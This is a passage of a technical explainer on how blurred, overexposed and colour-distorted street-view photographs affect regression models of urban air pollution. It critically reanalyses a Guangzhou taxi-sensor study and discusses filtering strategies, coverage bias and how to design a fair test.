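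Most of the shifts were small, and only nine exceeded the changes caused by reordering the questions. None of the nine came from blur, exposure or white balance, but the strongest exposure changes only multiplied or divided the light by about 2.8, which is mild compared with the nearly unrecognisable photographs from Guangzhou. The direction of a shift matters more than its size here, because reordering the questions moves scores both up and down and so averages out over many streets, while damage that nearly always makes a street look worse causes an error that grows as p × d.

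When three models scored the same damaged pictures, their scores shifted in the same direction for ten of the twelve qualities, but by different amounts. A correction estimated for one model would therefore be wrong for another.

Even without artificial damage, scores for photographs of the same unchanged street rose by 0.028 points per year. Google's images also became sharper and brighter over time, with more contrast. Allowing for the six statistics reduced the trend to 0.018, so better image quality probably explains some of the apparent improvement in the streets. Differences between cameras also cause systematic error. When Tan rendered 40 Mapillary panoramas through a narrow virtual camera and a wide one, the model wrongly detected physical changes in 23 of them, although both views came from the same panorama. Converting both views to a common field of view reduced this to two.

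Errors can also vary randomly from month to month but be shared by every street that Google photographs in the same month. Tan treated all captures of one city in one month as a campaign. Score changes on different streets had a correlation of 0.06 if the streets were photographed in the same two campaigns, and 0.00 if they were photographed in different ones. For greenery the correlation was 0.26, because the trees in a campaign are either all in leaf or all bare.

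A correlation of 0.06 sounds negligible, but it limits what averaging can do. If each street's error has a standard deviation of σ and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over N streets is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N)

As N grows, the second term approaches zero but the first remains. With ρ = 0.06, even thousands of streets give no more precision than about 17 independent ones (1 ÷ 0.06). For greenery the limit is about 4. Tan calculated that the average change for a district photographed in one pair of campaigns can't have a standard error below about 0.2 points, so changes smaller than about 0.6 points can't be detected. If the errors were independent, 60 locations would be enough to detect a change of 0.3 points. Comparing the district with unchanged streets from the same campaigns cancels the shared error.

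These are perception scores, and nobody has measured the same correlation for class shares from defective photographs. But a dirty lens or a wrong exposure setting could affect all the photographs from a day's driving in the same way. Season does have such a shared effect, and Zhao and colleagues found that ignoring it changed how places grouped into clusters. The adjusted Rand index was only 0.35, where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means chance agreement.

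### How much the photographs contribute

If the regression is fitted to the same mixture of photographs that it will use, bad photographs can at most remove the accuracy that good ones would have added. In the worst case the photographs carry no information, the fitted coefficients shrink towards zero and the model predicts from its other inputs, or predicts the average if it has none. If a model using only photographs has an R² of R, making them useless multiplies its mean squared error by 1 ÷ (1 − R). In Zhong and colleagues' comparison of algorithms, the best model, for nitric oxide, had an R² of 0.225, so its error would rise by 29%. For nitrogen dioxide, with an R² of 0.106, the rise would be 12%.

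Without refitting, there is no such ceiling. In the running example, true road shares have a standard deviation of 0.05, so leaving the road share out of the formula would add (20 × 0.05)² = 1.0 to the mean squared error. Keeping it adds 4.41 when 30% of the photographs are bad. The two added errors are equal when p × d equals the standard deviation of the true shares, which here happens when about 14% of the photographs are bad. Above that percentage, leaving the road share out gives the smaller error.

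Bad photographs also do less harm when a model has other informative data. In Amsterdam, where Yuan and colleagues had detailed traffic counts, no street-view feature ranked among the random forest's 20 most influential inputs. By Shapley values, which divide among the inputs the difference between each prediction and the average prediction, all the street-view features together accounted for 8% to 18%. When Yuan and colleagues removed the traffic counts, the features contributed more to the nitrogen dioxide models, and adding photographs raised R² by 0.02–0.08 at the fixed monitoring sites, up from 0–0.05. Bad photographs would therefore do more harm in a city without traffic data.

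Tan's other study, *Seeing the City or Recognizing the Place?*, extends this comparison beyond pollution. For population, scored from 0 to 9.9, the median of the five nearest areas had a mean absolute error of 1.78, while three vision-language models using photographs had errors of 2.03 to 2.65. For house prices, the median of nearby areas did about ten times better, but largely because the price data covered whole postal areas, so many neighbouring tracts shared the same value. In Seattle, the city's register was correct about pedestrian kerb ramps in 78% of cases, against 53% to 76% for the photographs.

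How much a bad photograph matters can vary within a single city. Tan compared two ways of predicting the number of floors in 448 buildings, one using photographs and the other using the floor counts of mapped buildings nearby. Photographs did better by about 5 percentage points when the nearest mapped building was within 100 metres, and by more than 30 points when it was over 400 metres away. Existing records can easily replace a blurred photograph in a well-mapped district, but where few buildings are mapped, the photograph may be the only evidence.

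Tan also swapped each photograph for one of a different place, which is probably about as misleading as a photograph can be. Accuracy fell by 59 to 67 percentage points for building type and by 35 to 46 for the number of floors. For road damage it fell by at most 4.6 points, because the models made little use of the photograph and rarely predicted damage, whatever it showed.

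## The Guangzhou air-pollution study

Zhong and colleagues measured how bad photographs affect a regression's predictions, which none of the image-quality research described earlier did. They studied air pollution in central Guangzhou, a city of almost 19 million people in southern China. They concluded that filtering out poor photographs improved predictions by 10% to 24%, depending on the pollutant, but most of this large improvement probably has other causes.

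Zhong and colleagues posted the study as a preprint on 19 September 2024 and published it in *Environmental Science & Technology* in 2025 under a slightly different title. At least one result changed between the two versions. The R² for nitrogen dioxide is 0.098 to 0.106 in the preprint, but Yuan and colleagues quote 0.098 to 0.110 from the journal version. Other figures may differ by similar amounts.

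### Taxis, grid cells and photographs

From 1 February to 31 March 2023, 314 taxis driving around the city measured four pollutants every 15 seconds: nitric oxide (NO), nitrogen dioxide (NO₂), particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres (PM2.5) and particles smaller than 10 micrometres (PM10). The taxis produced 15.5 million records, of which 4.9 million remained after cleaning.

Zhong and colleagues divided the road network into 4,617 cells of 200 by 200 metres and took the median reading in each cell, which had about 1,070 readings on average. Taxis pass through some cells mostly at rush hour and others mostly at night, so the researchers first adjusted for the time of day by multiplying the readings by the ratio of the daily to the hourly concentration at official monitoring stations.

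The 382,755 photographs came from Baidu. The researchers requested images every 25 metres along the roads, in four directions, within circles of 100 to 500 metres around the centre of each cell. Mask2Former assigned each pixel to one of the 19 Cityscapes classes, and the researchers averaged each class's share of the pixels over all photographs in a circle.

The Guangzhou study compared four regression methods: stepwise linear regression, a random forest, a neural network and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the previous ones. It evaluated all four with ten-fold cross-validation.

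### Most of the variation remained unexplained

The first comparison used only photographs facing forward along the road, taken within 200 metres of each cell's centre. The random forest did best for every pollutant.

| Pollutant | R², linear model | R², random forest | Mean squared error, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO | 0.137 | 0.225 | 9.1 |
| NO₂ | 0.101 | 0.106 | 17.9 |
| PM2.5 | 0.032 | 0.093 | 8.3 |
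| PM10 | 0.055 | 0.082 | 8.9 |

The best model left at least three-quarters of the variation between cells unexplained. Zhong and colleagues emphasise instead that their predictions were mostly within 2.5 units of the measured value (parts per billion for the gases, micrograms per cubic metre for the particles). The errors were small partly because the cells did not differ much. Dividing the mean squared error by 1 − R² gives the variance of the measurements, which implies a standard deviation of about 3 units for both kinds of particle and 4.5 for NO₂. If the PM2.5 values follow a bell curve, predicting the city average everywhere would give a mean absolute error of about 2.4, compared with 2.2 for the random forest.

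Much of the remaining error is unrelated to the photographs. *High-resolution urban air pollution and thermal comfort mapping* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the sensors on the same taxis. The NO₂ sensor can take up to 80 seconds to respond fully. A taxi moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers about 670 metres in that time, so a reading can partly reflect air from three cells back. The particle sensor's stated accuracy for PM2.5 is 10 micrograms or 10%, whichever is larger, which is more than three times the standard deviation between cells. Taking the median of many readings from many taxis removes much of this error, but it does not correct the NO₂ sensor's delay.

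The time-of-day adjustment also adds uncertainty because it assumes that pollution on the road rises and falls with pollution at the official stations. Zhong, Lu and colleagues compared hourly readings within 500 metres of six stations and found correlations of 0.88 for PM10 and 0.78 for PM2.5, but only 0.48 for NO₂.

The PM2.5 concentrations also seem to depend on how the researchers processed the data. The random forest's mean absolute error was 2.2 micrograms per cubic metre, or 3.5% of the measured values, which implies a typical concentration of about 62. Zhong, Lu and colleagues report an average of 43.7 from the same fleet in the same two months. They used 50-metre road segments instead of cells, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

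The Baidu photographs and the taxis' air measurements were also taken at different times. NO correlated most strongly with the share of trucks in the photographs, but those trucks may not have been there when the taxis measured the air. Yuan and colleagues describe a Toronto study in which cars photographed the street and measured the air at the same moment. Its model reached an R² of 0.66 for ultrafine particles, but it also used weather data and predicted ten-second averages, so this result is only loosely comparable with the Guangzhou one.

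The R² values in the table may be too high. Neighbouring cells have centres 200 metres apart, so the circles of 200-metre radius around them overlap by 39% of their area. The random folds often put one neighbour in the training data and the other in the test data, although they share many photographs.

### What the detectors flagged

Zhong and colleagues tested the photographs' pixels for blur, wrong exposure and colour distortion, and flagged 57,790 photographs as low-quality. They report this as 16.25% of all images, but it is 15.1% of the 382,755 photographs. Their percentage would fit a total of about 355,600, so they may have left some photographs out of the test.

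| Defect | Share of flagged photographs | Approximate number | Share of all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 51.04% | 29,500 | 7.7% |
| Overexposure | 47.21% | 27,300 | 7.1% |
| Blur | 1.47% | 850 | 0.2% |
| Underexposure | 0.29% | 170 | 0.04% |

The first column adds up to 100%, so each photograph has only one label, even if it was both dark and blurred.

About half of the flagged photographs have the mildest defect. The three more serious defects affect about 28,300 photographs, or 7.4% of the total, and 96% of these are overexposed.

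The true numbers could be quite different. Zhong and colleagues do not give their thresholds for blur and colour or report any comparison with human labels. Yuan and colleagues found no poor images among the 2,000 Google photographs of Amsterdam that they checked by eye, so the true rate there is very probably below 0.15%, about a hundredth of the rate in Guangzhou. Baidu may publish far more bad photographs than Google, or the pixel tests may flag many that a person would accept.

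The colour-distortion test is the most likely source of false alarms, because a photograph of a red-brick or tree-lined street can fail it even when the colours are accurate. Some of the photographs labelled "colour-distorted" may therefore have been undistorted, which could help to explain why the vision model performed so well on them.

### Errors by defect

In the example photographs with blur or wrong exposure, the road share was more than double its normal level, while buildings, sky and cars went unrecognised. These are individual examples, and Zhong and colleagues had no good photographs of the same scenes for comparison, so they did not measure how much poor image quality shifted the features.

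They did report prediction errors for each type of defect, with blur and underexposure combined. The table shows the random forest's mean squared errors alongside the first comparison's results for all cells.

| Pollutant | All cells | Colour distortion | Blur or underexposure | Overexposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO | 9.1 | 8.4 | 10.2 | 14.2 |
| NO₂ | 17.9 | 19.5 | 23.7 | 43.9 |
| PM2.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 18.1 | 78.9 |
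| PM10 | 8.9 | 10.7 | 21.3 | 61.3 |

Overexposure was the most harmful defect for every pollutant. Colour distortion was the least harmful, and for NO the error with colour distortion was slightly lower than the error for all cells. This order is consistent with the example photographs.

However, the errors under overexposure are too large for the photographs to have caused them. The variance of PM2.5 across all cells was about 9, so predicting the average everywhere would give a mean squared error of about 9. A model with useless photographs would make predictions close to the average, so it could hardly do much worse than that in typical places. An error of 78.9 means that the cells in this group had much more extreme PM2.5 readings than the rest. Taxis took those readings, so overexposed photographs could not have affected them.

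This group must also have been small, because if the error averaged 8.3 over all cells, at most about a tenth of them could have had an average error of 78.9. Yet there were 27,300 overexposed photographs, enough for six in every cell. Zhong and colleagues do not explain how they selected the cells for each defect, and they acknowledge that the different group sizes bias the comparison.

The published errors for overexposure and PM2.5 show another sign of instability. The root mean squared error is normally the square root of the mean squared error, which would be 8.9 here, but the reported value is 8.0. Such a gap arises when researchers calculate both measures for each fold and then average them, and it is large only if the folds differ a lot. Here it implies that the error in a fold typically differed by about 4 from the average of 8. In the first comparison, which used all cells, the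 gap was almost zero. A few extreme cells probably dominated the results for overexposure.

The result for blur and underexposure is also doubtful, because only about 1,020 photographs had either defect. If one of a cell's 20 photographs is blurred, adding 0.35 to that photograph's road share raises the cell's average by less than 0.02. The bad photographs could not have doubled the error for PM2.5 unless they were concentrated in a few cells, such as those with tunnels.

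Zhong and colleagues also write that the linear model "almost fails in all prediction tasks" on these groups, which is too strong as a general description. For NO₂ under overexposure, its mean squared error was slightly lower than the random forest's (43.6 against 43.9), and for PM2.5 under colour distortion it was only 6% higher. The linear model did much worse for NO with blurred or underexposed photographs, where its mean squared error was 40.8, four times the random forest's. Its mean absolute error there was only 28% higher (3.07 against 2.39), so a few very large errors caused most of the difference in mean squared error.

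### Comparing cleaner and worse places

For their main result, Zhong and colleagues sorted the cells into six groups by their share of low-quality photographs: 0%, 0–5%, 5–10%, 10–15%, 15–20% and 20–30%. Errors rose unevenly with this share. The improvement of 10% to 24% is the difference between the group with no flagged photographs and the worst group.

The groups contain different places, and Zhong and colleagues did not remove the bad photographs from a cell and predict its pollution again. They still describe the difference between the groups as the effect of "filtering out all low-quality" images.

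Photographs without defects may also be more common on some kinds of street. For example, a photograph of a wide road under a pale sky is more likely to fail the overexposure test than one of a narrow street between tall buildings. In Guangzhou, the highest concentrations of NO and NO₂ were along major roads at the edge of the study area. If pollution also varies more there, any model would make larger errors in those cells, even with perfect photographs.

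The group with no flagged photographs is particularly unusual. Suppose bad photographs made up 15% of the total and were spread at random. A cell with 20 photographs would then have a 4% chance of containing none, and a cell with 40 would have about a 0.15% chance. The group would consist of fewer than 200 of the 4,617 cells, nearly all with few photographs. If it was larger, bad photographs must have clustered in certain places, and the cells without any were different from the rest. The comparison is unreliable in both cases.

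Small groups also produce differences by chance. With 100 cells in a group and errors that follow a bell curve, the mean squared error would vary by about 14% from one random sample to another. Zhong and colleagues compared the cleanest group with the worst of the other five, and the worst of five noisy numbers tends to be high. In groups of 100, the worst group's error would average about 16% above the cleanest group's even if photograph quality had no effect. If the cells were divided equally, with 770 per group, the difference would be about 6%. The preprint gives no group sizes in its text and does not name the error measure behind the percentages.

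### How much of the gap could come from photographs

R² limits how much of the difference the photographs could have caused. A model refitted on useless photographs predicts the average, so replacing them with useful ones reduces the error by at most a fraction R², as long as the places are otherwise similar.

The next table compares this limit with the reported improvements. Its last column accounts for the best sampling method Zhong and colleagues found, which averaged all four directions within 100 metres of a cell's centre. They report that it improved their results by 4.4%, 13.5%, 5.8% and 9.7% for the four pollutants. The R² values in that column are estimates, calculated by treating these percentages as reductions in mean squared error.

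| Pollutant | Cleanest group against worst | R², first comparison | R², best sampling (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO | 24.0% | 0.225 | 0.26 |
| NO₂ | 10.1% | 0.106 | 0.23 |
| PM2.5 | 23.4% | 0.093 | 0.15 |
| PM10 | 21.2% | 0.082 | 0.17 |

For both kinds of particle, the reported improvement is larger than the limit, even with the best sampling. The photographs alone could explain the PM2.5 result only if they accounted for 23% of the variation in the cleanest places and none in the worst group, where at least 70% of the photographs passed every test.

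A model fitted once to all the cells and then applied to each group could exceed the limit, because misleading inputs push its predictions away from the average. But even if every photograph in the worst group showed a random other place, the PM2.5 gap for such a model would reach only 17% to 25%. Other differences between the groups must explain most of the particle results.

The NO₂ result is within the limit, so bad photographs could in principle explain it. It is also the smallest of the four results, which is odd if falsely detected road is the main cause of the errors. NO₂ correlated more strongly with the road share than with any other class, so it should have been among the pollutants most affected.

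The choice of photographs mattered about as much as their quality. For NO₂, the best sampling method improved the result by 13.5%, more than the 10.1% difference between the cleanest and worst groups. Errors generally rose as the circle's radius grew from 100 to 500 metres, probably because distant streets add irrelevant information. At a radius of 200 metres, forward-facing photographs alone did better than the average of all four directions for the two kinds of particle.

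### The later gains of 7% to 9%

In a second test, Zhong and colleagues started from the best sampling method and removed every cell in which more than 20% of the photographs were flagged. They report that this improved all four models, by 7.35% for NO, 9.44% for NO₂, 7.98% for PM2.5 and 8.17% for PM10.

These percentages compare the best-performing model with the worst-performing one, so they show how much the choice of algorithm matters, not how much filtering helps. In the experiments on circle size, before any filtering, the random forest had beaten the other methods by 10% to 15% in mean squared error. The before-and-after comparison has the same weakness as the six groups, because the cells that remain after filtering don't cover the same places as the full set.

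### What the study supports

The real effect can be roughly estimated for NO₂. If a quarter of a cell's photographs are flagged and about half of those have only a colour problem, 12.5% have a serious defect. If each of these overstates the road share by 0.35, and the coefficient is 20 as in the earlier example, the prediction would be off by about 0.9 units, which would add about 4% to the mean squared error of 17.9. The coefficient is invented, and one twice as large would add 17%, but refitting the model to the same mixture of photographs would remove part of the error. An increase in the error of a few per cent is therefore plausible, and one of 10% is possible.

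Errors rose for all four pollutants, but this is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. The four models used the same cells and photographs, so an unusual group of places would affect all of them. PM2.5 also makes up most of PM10 (77%, according to Zhong, Lu and colleagues), so the results for these two pollutants are close to a single result.

The evidence on individual photographs is stronger. The examples of washed-out streets being labelled as road fit the benchmark results, although the benchmarks did not show such a large increase in road. For colour distortion, the prediction errors for NO and NO₂ were close to those for all cells, as the fairly accurate class shares would suggest.

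Removing slightly tinted photographs would therefore mostly reduce the number of good photographs to average. Researchers using Baidu's images of Guangzhou would do better to count each defect separately and start with overexposure, because it affects about 27 times as many photographs as blur and underexposure combined.

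## What filtering gains and what it costs

Researchers use "filtering" to mean dropping the bad photographs at a location and averaging the rest, dropping the whole location, or dropping the hard cases from the test data. Any of these can lower the reported error, but only dropping bad photographs can improve the prediction for a particular location from its own pictures, and dropping a location leaves it with no prediction.

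### Dropping photographs and keeping the place

Removing a bad photograph removes its error, but it also leaves fewer photographs to average. Take a location with 20 photographs, of which 4 are bad. This is an ordinary case in Guangzhou, where Zhong and colleagues' cells generally had at least 20 photographs, with 10% to 30% of them flagged. Suppose the road share varies between good photographs with a standard deviation of 0.12, and the vision model adds a shift of d to every bad one. With N photographs, a fraction p of them bad, the expected squared error of the average road share is

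(p × d)² + 0.12² ÷ N

If d is 0.35, keeping all 20 photographs gives 0.0049 + 0.0007 = 0.0056. Dropping the four bad ones removes the first term and raises the second to 0.0144 ÷ 16 = 0.0009.

| Shift in each bad photograph | Keep all 20 | Drop the 4 bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 (washed out) | 0.0056 | 0.0009 |
| 0.067 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 0.01 (mild tint) | 0.0007 | 0.0009 |

The break-even shift is 0.12 × √(N ÷ (B × G)), where B is the number of bad photographs, G the number of good ones and N the total. It is 0.123 for 1 bad photograph out of 20, 0.067 for 4 out of 20, and 0.03 for 20 out of 100. The last value is the lowest because averaging many photographs leaves little random error, so a smaller shift is enough to justify filtering.

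The two possible mistakes have very different costs. With the earlier coefficient of 20 on road share, keeping four washed-out photographs adds 1.9 to the squared error of the predicted nitrogen dioxide, but needlessly dropping four tinted ones adds only 0.07. The random forest's mean squared error in Guangzhou was 17.9, so the second mistake would hardly be noticeable. (Filtering gains less if the researcher fitted the formula to the same mixture of photographs.)

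Missing one washed-out photograph adds about as much error as discarding four good ones, so a detector can be fairly crude. If it removes all four washed-out photographs and four good ones, the squared error is 0.0012. If it removes only three of the washed-out ones and no good ones, the error is about 0.0013.

This holds only if the discarded good photographs are a random sample of the views. In the made-up example with four views of one spot, the average road share was 0.25. If low sun in the direction of travel makes the program reject the view ahead, which had a road share of 0.40, the average falls to 0.20 and the formula's prediction falls from 29.6 to 28.6, although the three remaining photographs are perfect. Keeping the washed-out view would have been worse, since a shift of 0.35 in its road share raises the average to 0.34. With several photographs in each direction, a researcher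 can avoid most of this problem by averaging the good ones within each direction first and then averaging the four directions.

### Dropping whole locations

*From Pixels to Urban Policy-Intelligence*, a 2025 paper on the lasting effects of redlining (the historical practice of denying mortgages to whole neighbourhoods in American cities), removed blank frames and other unusable Google images. It then excluded every census block group, a small statistical area, that had fewer than 10 valid images left. This reduced the retrieved images from 24,032 to 19,480, covering 1,145 block groups. The minimum of 10 protects against averages based on very few photographs, but the results don't cover the excluded areas.

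Excluding locations can also make a model look better without changing a single prediction. Imagine a city with 100 measured locations:

| | Wide roads | Other streets | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Average nitrogen dioxide | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| Mean squared error | 30 | 12 | 17.4 |

Photographs of wide roads show more pale sky, so more of them fail the overexposure test. If filtering out locations with flagged photographs removes half of the wide roads and a tenth of the other streets, 78 locations remain. Their mean squared error is 15.5, an apparent improvement of 11%, and their average nitrogen dioxide is 31.9 instead of 33.

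Something similar may have happened when Zhong and colleagues removed cells in Guangzhou, because nitrogen dioxide there tended to be higher where the photographs showed more sky.

Leaving bad locations out when fitting the formula still makes sense, because their misread class shares can distort the coefficients. A researcher can check whether this helps by using the new formula to predict all locations, including those left out.

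### Dropping the hard cases from the test

Kaur, Karmakar and Imran (2026), in *Filtering-out poor-quality images for data preparation*, report some of the largest gains from filtering. They used two public collections of deliberately damaged pictures, one of traffic signs and one of 100 everyday objects, and studied six kinds of damage in each. They gave every picture an SSIM score, which measures its similarity to the undamaged original, and tried a series of thresholds for each kind of damage. At each threshold they removed the pictures that scored lower, trained a small convolutional network on 80% of the rest, and measured its accuracy on the other 20%. They chose the threshold with the highest accuracy, provided enough pictures remained.

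Removing every test picture below the chosen threshold raised the network's average accuracy from 77.0% to 84.9% for objects and from 77.5% to 93.8% for traffic signs.

The next table shows the conditions in which the filter removed pictures and changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. The last column is the share of pictures kept multiplied by the accuracy on them, assuming the filter removed the same share of the test set as of the data used for training and choosing the threshold.

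| Damage | Pictures kept | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, filter | Correct answers out of all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects: overexposure | 12% | 0.96% | 36.6% | 4% |
| Objects: blur | 20% | 89.3% | 95.2% | 19% |
| Objects: speckle noise | 64% | 81.8% | 87.6% | 56% |
| Signs: snow | 80% | 0.7% | 95.1% | 76% |
| Signs: blur | 20% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 18% |
| Signs: shadow | 20% | 95.0% | 95.3% | 19% |
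| Signs: darkness | 80% | 95.6% | 94.5% | 76% |

For blurred objects, the filter raised accuracy from 89.3% to 95.2% by rejecting four pictures in five, so the higher figure covers only the easiest fifth of the test set. Of all the blurred pictures, the unfiltered network recognised 89% and the filtered one about 19%.

Most of the average gain comes from two conditions. Snow accounts for 96% of the improvement for signs, and overexposure for 75% of the improvement for objects. Without snow, the average gain for signs is 0.7 points. The unfiltered scores in these two conditions suggest that training failed. On overexposed pictures, the network was right 1% of the time, the same as guessing among 100 objects. Four-fifths of the snow pictures passed the filter, so a network that recognised 95% of those would have scored at least 76% on the full set, but the actual score was 0.7%.

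Another result suggests that training was unstable. When Kaur and colleagues smoothed the darkened signs with a standard noise filter before training, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 1.9%, a much larger drop than light smoothing should cause. Removing the worst pictures may have stabilised training, which is a benefit, but a gentler training setting might have done the same without losing any pictures. Kaur and colleagues also write that signs 1 to 7 were used for training and signs 8 to 14 for testing. A network can't name signs it has never seen, so the actual split must have been different.

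A street-view researcher could not use the method directly, because calculating SSIM requires the undamaged original. The best threshold also ranged from 0.02 for speckle noise to 0.9 for blurred objects, so the user would have to know the type of defect before choosing one.

Leaving out hard cases is reasonable when another picture will soon be available. Arct, Świderski and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of CNN and Transformer Architectures for Flowering Phase Classification*, trained networks to recognise whether a lime tree in Poznań was in flower. A fixed camera photographed the tree every ten minutes throughout 2022. They labelled the exposure of 550 pictures by hand, trained a classifier on 12 measures such as clipping, contrast and sharpness, and used it to remove badly exposed pictures before both training and testing. The best network reached an F1 score of 0.988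 on the well-exposed pictures. That score does not measure performance on dark or washed-out pictures, but this hardly matters because a tree flowers for days, which leaves time for a better picture. Many streets, however, have photographs from only one drive, so a rejected picture may have no replacement.

### Before and after in Shinjuku

*Method for Applying Crowdsourced Street-Level Imagery Data to Evaluate Street-Level Greenness* (Zheng and Amemiya, 2023) is the closest thing to a before-and-after test on street-view images. It compares the greenery visible in Mapillary photographs of Shinjuku, a central ward of Tokyo, with a survey by the ward's government. In 2016, the government photographed every road direction at 287 intersections with the same kind of lens at the same height, and counted the green pixels.

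Zheng and Amemiya trained a classifier on 480 Mapillary photographs that five volunteers had labelled suitable or unsuitable. Its 18 inputs included brightness, sharpness, the share of the image that a segmentation model assigned to each class, and the position of the vanishing point, which shows whether the camera was level and pointed along the road. On 96 photographs held back for testing, 92% of those it accepted were suitable, and it accepted 79% of the suitable ones. It then accepted 282 of 1,049 photographs near the surveyed intersections.

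| | All photographs | Accepted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,049 | 282 |
| Road directions covered | 114 | 75 |
| Intersections covered | 96 | 49 |
| Root mean squared error | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Average bias | −27% | −17% |
| Rank correlation with the survey | 0.740 | 0.829 |

All three measures of accuracy improved, but the two columns cover different sets of road directions, because the filter left 39 directions without any photograph. If the estimates for those directions had a root mean squared error of about 0.14 before filtering, removing them would be enough to explain the drop from 0.11 to 0.09. That is quite possible, because a direction with only unsuitable photographs is likely to have a poor estimate.

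The published averages also imply that greenery in the government survey was about 15.4% in the 75 remaining directions and 13.3% in the 39 lost ones. Filtering therefore leaves a slightly greener sample for describing Shinjuku.

Zheng and Amemiya's filter also rejects sharp, well-exposed pictures that point sideways or show a motorway, so the benefit of image quality can't be separated from that of a consistent viewpoint. The filter probably improved the estimates for some of the 75 directions, but the comparison doesn't include their error before filtering, which is needed to show this.

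### Which streets disappear

Defective photographs come in clusters, so filtering them out reduces coverage more than removing the same number at random would. A car driving west in the late afternoon faces the sun for the whole length of a street, so one overexposed photograph usually has overexposed neighbours. Tunnels are dark on every visit. In a volunteer collection, one dirty windscreen can spoil the photographs of every street on a driver's route. *StreetSurfaceVis* (2024), a collection of German road photographs from Mapillary, lists the device, its position in the vehicle, the light and the weather as causes of uneven quality. In Shinjuku, 213 photographs, almost 20% of those retrieved, had the wrong compass direction, and all of them came from two prolific contributors. Zheng and Amemiya corrected the directions by hand. Deleting the photographs would have removed much of the two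 contributors' work and perhaps the only pictures of some streets.

Filtering rules can also exclude whole types of place. *GeoFidelity-Bench* (2026), a test of AI-generated street scenes, uses real Mapillary photographs as references and keeps only those with a Laplacian variance of at least 80 and an average brightness between 55 and 215. Buildings must also fill 3% to 70% of the photograph and sky 1% to 55%. A photograph with the average building share in Qi's Blacksburg data, 1.9%, would fail. These limits may suit a collection of typical urban scenes, but in a pollution study they would remove the lowest and highest values of variables that the regression needs.

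The same benchmark requires the sun to be at least 20 degrees above the horizon, which removes night scenes and most pictures taken against a low sun. In Helsinki, the midday sun stays below 20 degrees from about 20 October to 22 February, so this rule would remove every winter photograph of the city, and most trees in the remaining photographs would be in leaf. *A Global Feature-Rich Network Dataset of Cities and Dashboard* describes a simpler rule for Mapillary photographs, keeping only those taken between 9 am and 5 pm and within 20 degrees of the street's direction. This rule gives the segmentation model the forward views it was trained on, but it also discards much of the rush hour, which makes the photographs less useful for studying traffic.

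Filtering by age or sharpness may affect rich and poor areas differently. *Street View for Whom?* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared the age of Google's latest images with census data in Atlanta, Chicago, Detroit and Seattle. In Seattle, areas with higher incomes and house prices tended to have older images (correlations of 0.28 and 0.34), and areas with more non-white residents tended to have newer ones (−0.28). Tan found that Google's images have become sharper over time, so a strict sharpness test could remove more photographs from Seattle's wealthier areas. The effect would probably be small, because the correlations are weak, and in Detroit the links with income and race were close to zero.

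Street-view coverage is incomplete even before filtering. *Coverage and Bias of Street View Imagery in Mapping the Urban Environment* found that Google's images of central London show only 62.4% of buildings and, on average, 12.4% of each building's façade, and that they over-represent non-residential buildings. *Artifacts of Idiosyncracy in Global Street View Data* found that some of the 28 cities it examined, such as Los Angeles and Auckland, have images of most roads but far more images in some neighbourhoods than in others. A rule that requires a minimum number of good photographs per location would remove the neighbourhoods with the fewest images first.

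A filter can also widen existing gaps in representation. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) audited a filter that keeps web images and captions when a model rates them as matching well. Some marginalised groups were already rare before filtering, and the filter removed their data at a higher rate than other people's. Street-view collections could show the same pattern if the places with the fewest volunteers also have the worst cameras.

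### A fair test

To measure the effect of filtering photographs, a researcher should first fix the list of locations and their measurements, then predict every location twice, once from all its photographs and once from only those that pass the filter. Both runs need the same cross-validation folds, and each fold should consist of whole districts, because neighbouring locations share photographs.

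Filtering will leave some locations with no photographs. The researcher should keep these locations in the test with a fallback prediction, such as the average of the nearest measured locations, and report how many there are. Otherwise, filtering removes whole locations from the test, as in Shinjuku.

A random control is also necessary. For each location, the program removes as many photographs as the detector flagged, but chooses them at random from the same directions. Twenty such runs show how much the error changes just from averaging fewer photographs and refitting the regression model. If filtering by quality were no better than random removal, the probability of it giving a lower error than all twenty runs would be 1 in 21, or about 5%.

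Comparing the same locations also makes small effects easier to detect. In the earlier calculation, the mean squared error varied by about 14% by chance between groups of 100 cells, mostly because some cells are harder to predict than others. Subtracting the two errors for each cell and averaging the differences cancels out this variation in difficulty. Resampling whole districts then gives the uncertainty of the average.

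A researcher can filter the photographs used to fit the model, the new photographs, both or neither. The test should include all four combinations, because simulations by Luijken and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between the two sets matters.

Zhong and colleagues have already flagged each photograph in Guangzhou and calculated its class shares, so to run this test they would only have to average the shares again and refit the models. Google's images of Amsterdam would be poorly suited to the test because Yuan and colleagues found them to be clean.

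### Setting the threshold

A threshold can be a fixed value or a fixed percentage. For *Space2Ground 2.0*, a 2026 collection of street-level and satellite images of farmland, the researchers calculated several quality scores that don't require an undamaged original for comparison. They removed the photographs in the lowest 5% on each score, which came to 33,256 of 505,904, or 6.6%. A percentage adapts to different cameras, but it removes the same share of a clean collection as of a bad one. The same rule would discard thousands of good photographs from the Amsterdam images.

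The break-even formula gives a more direct way to choose a threshold. A researcher can take a few hundred good photographs from the same source, darken, brighten or blur them in steps, and record the detector's score and the shift in each class share at each step. The threshold for each defect is the score at which the shift passes the break-even value for a typical location. Real defects are usually more harmful than simulated ones, so the right threshold is probably somewhat stricter. Mild tints may never cause a shift that large, so the researcher may be able to leave out the colour test.

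The result depends on which class shares the regression uses, so blurred photographs may be usable in a study of sky visibility but not in a study of pavements.

A researcher who chooses the threshold by comparing errors at several settings needs a complete set of validation locations, separate from the final test. Kaur and colleagues measured validation accuracy only on the pictures that passed each threshold, so stricter thresholds were tested on easier pictures, and only a required minimum number of pictures limited how strict the chosen threshold could be. With a complete set, the error should fall as the filter removes the worst photographs and rise again once it starts to remove useful ones. If the error barely changes over a wide range of thresholds, the loosest one in that range is the best choice because it keeps the most streets.

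## Weighting, repairing and sturdier models

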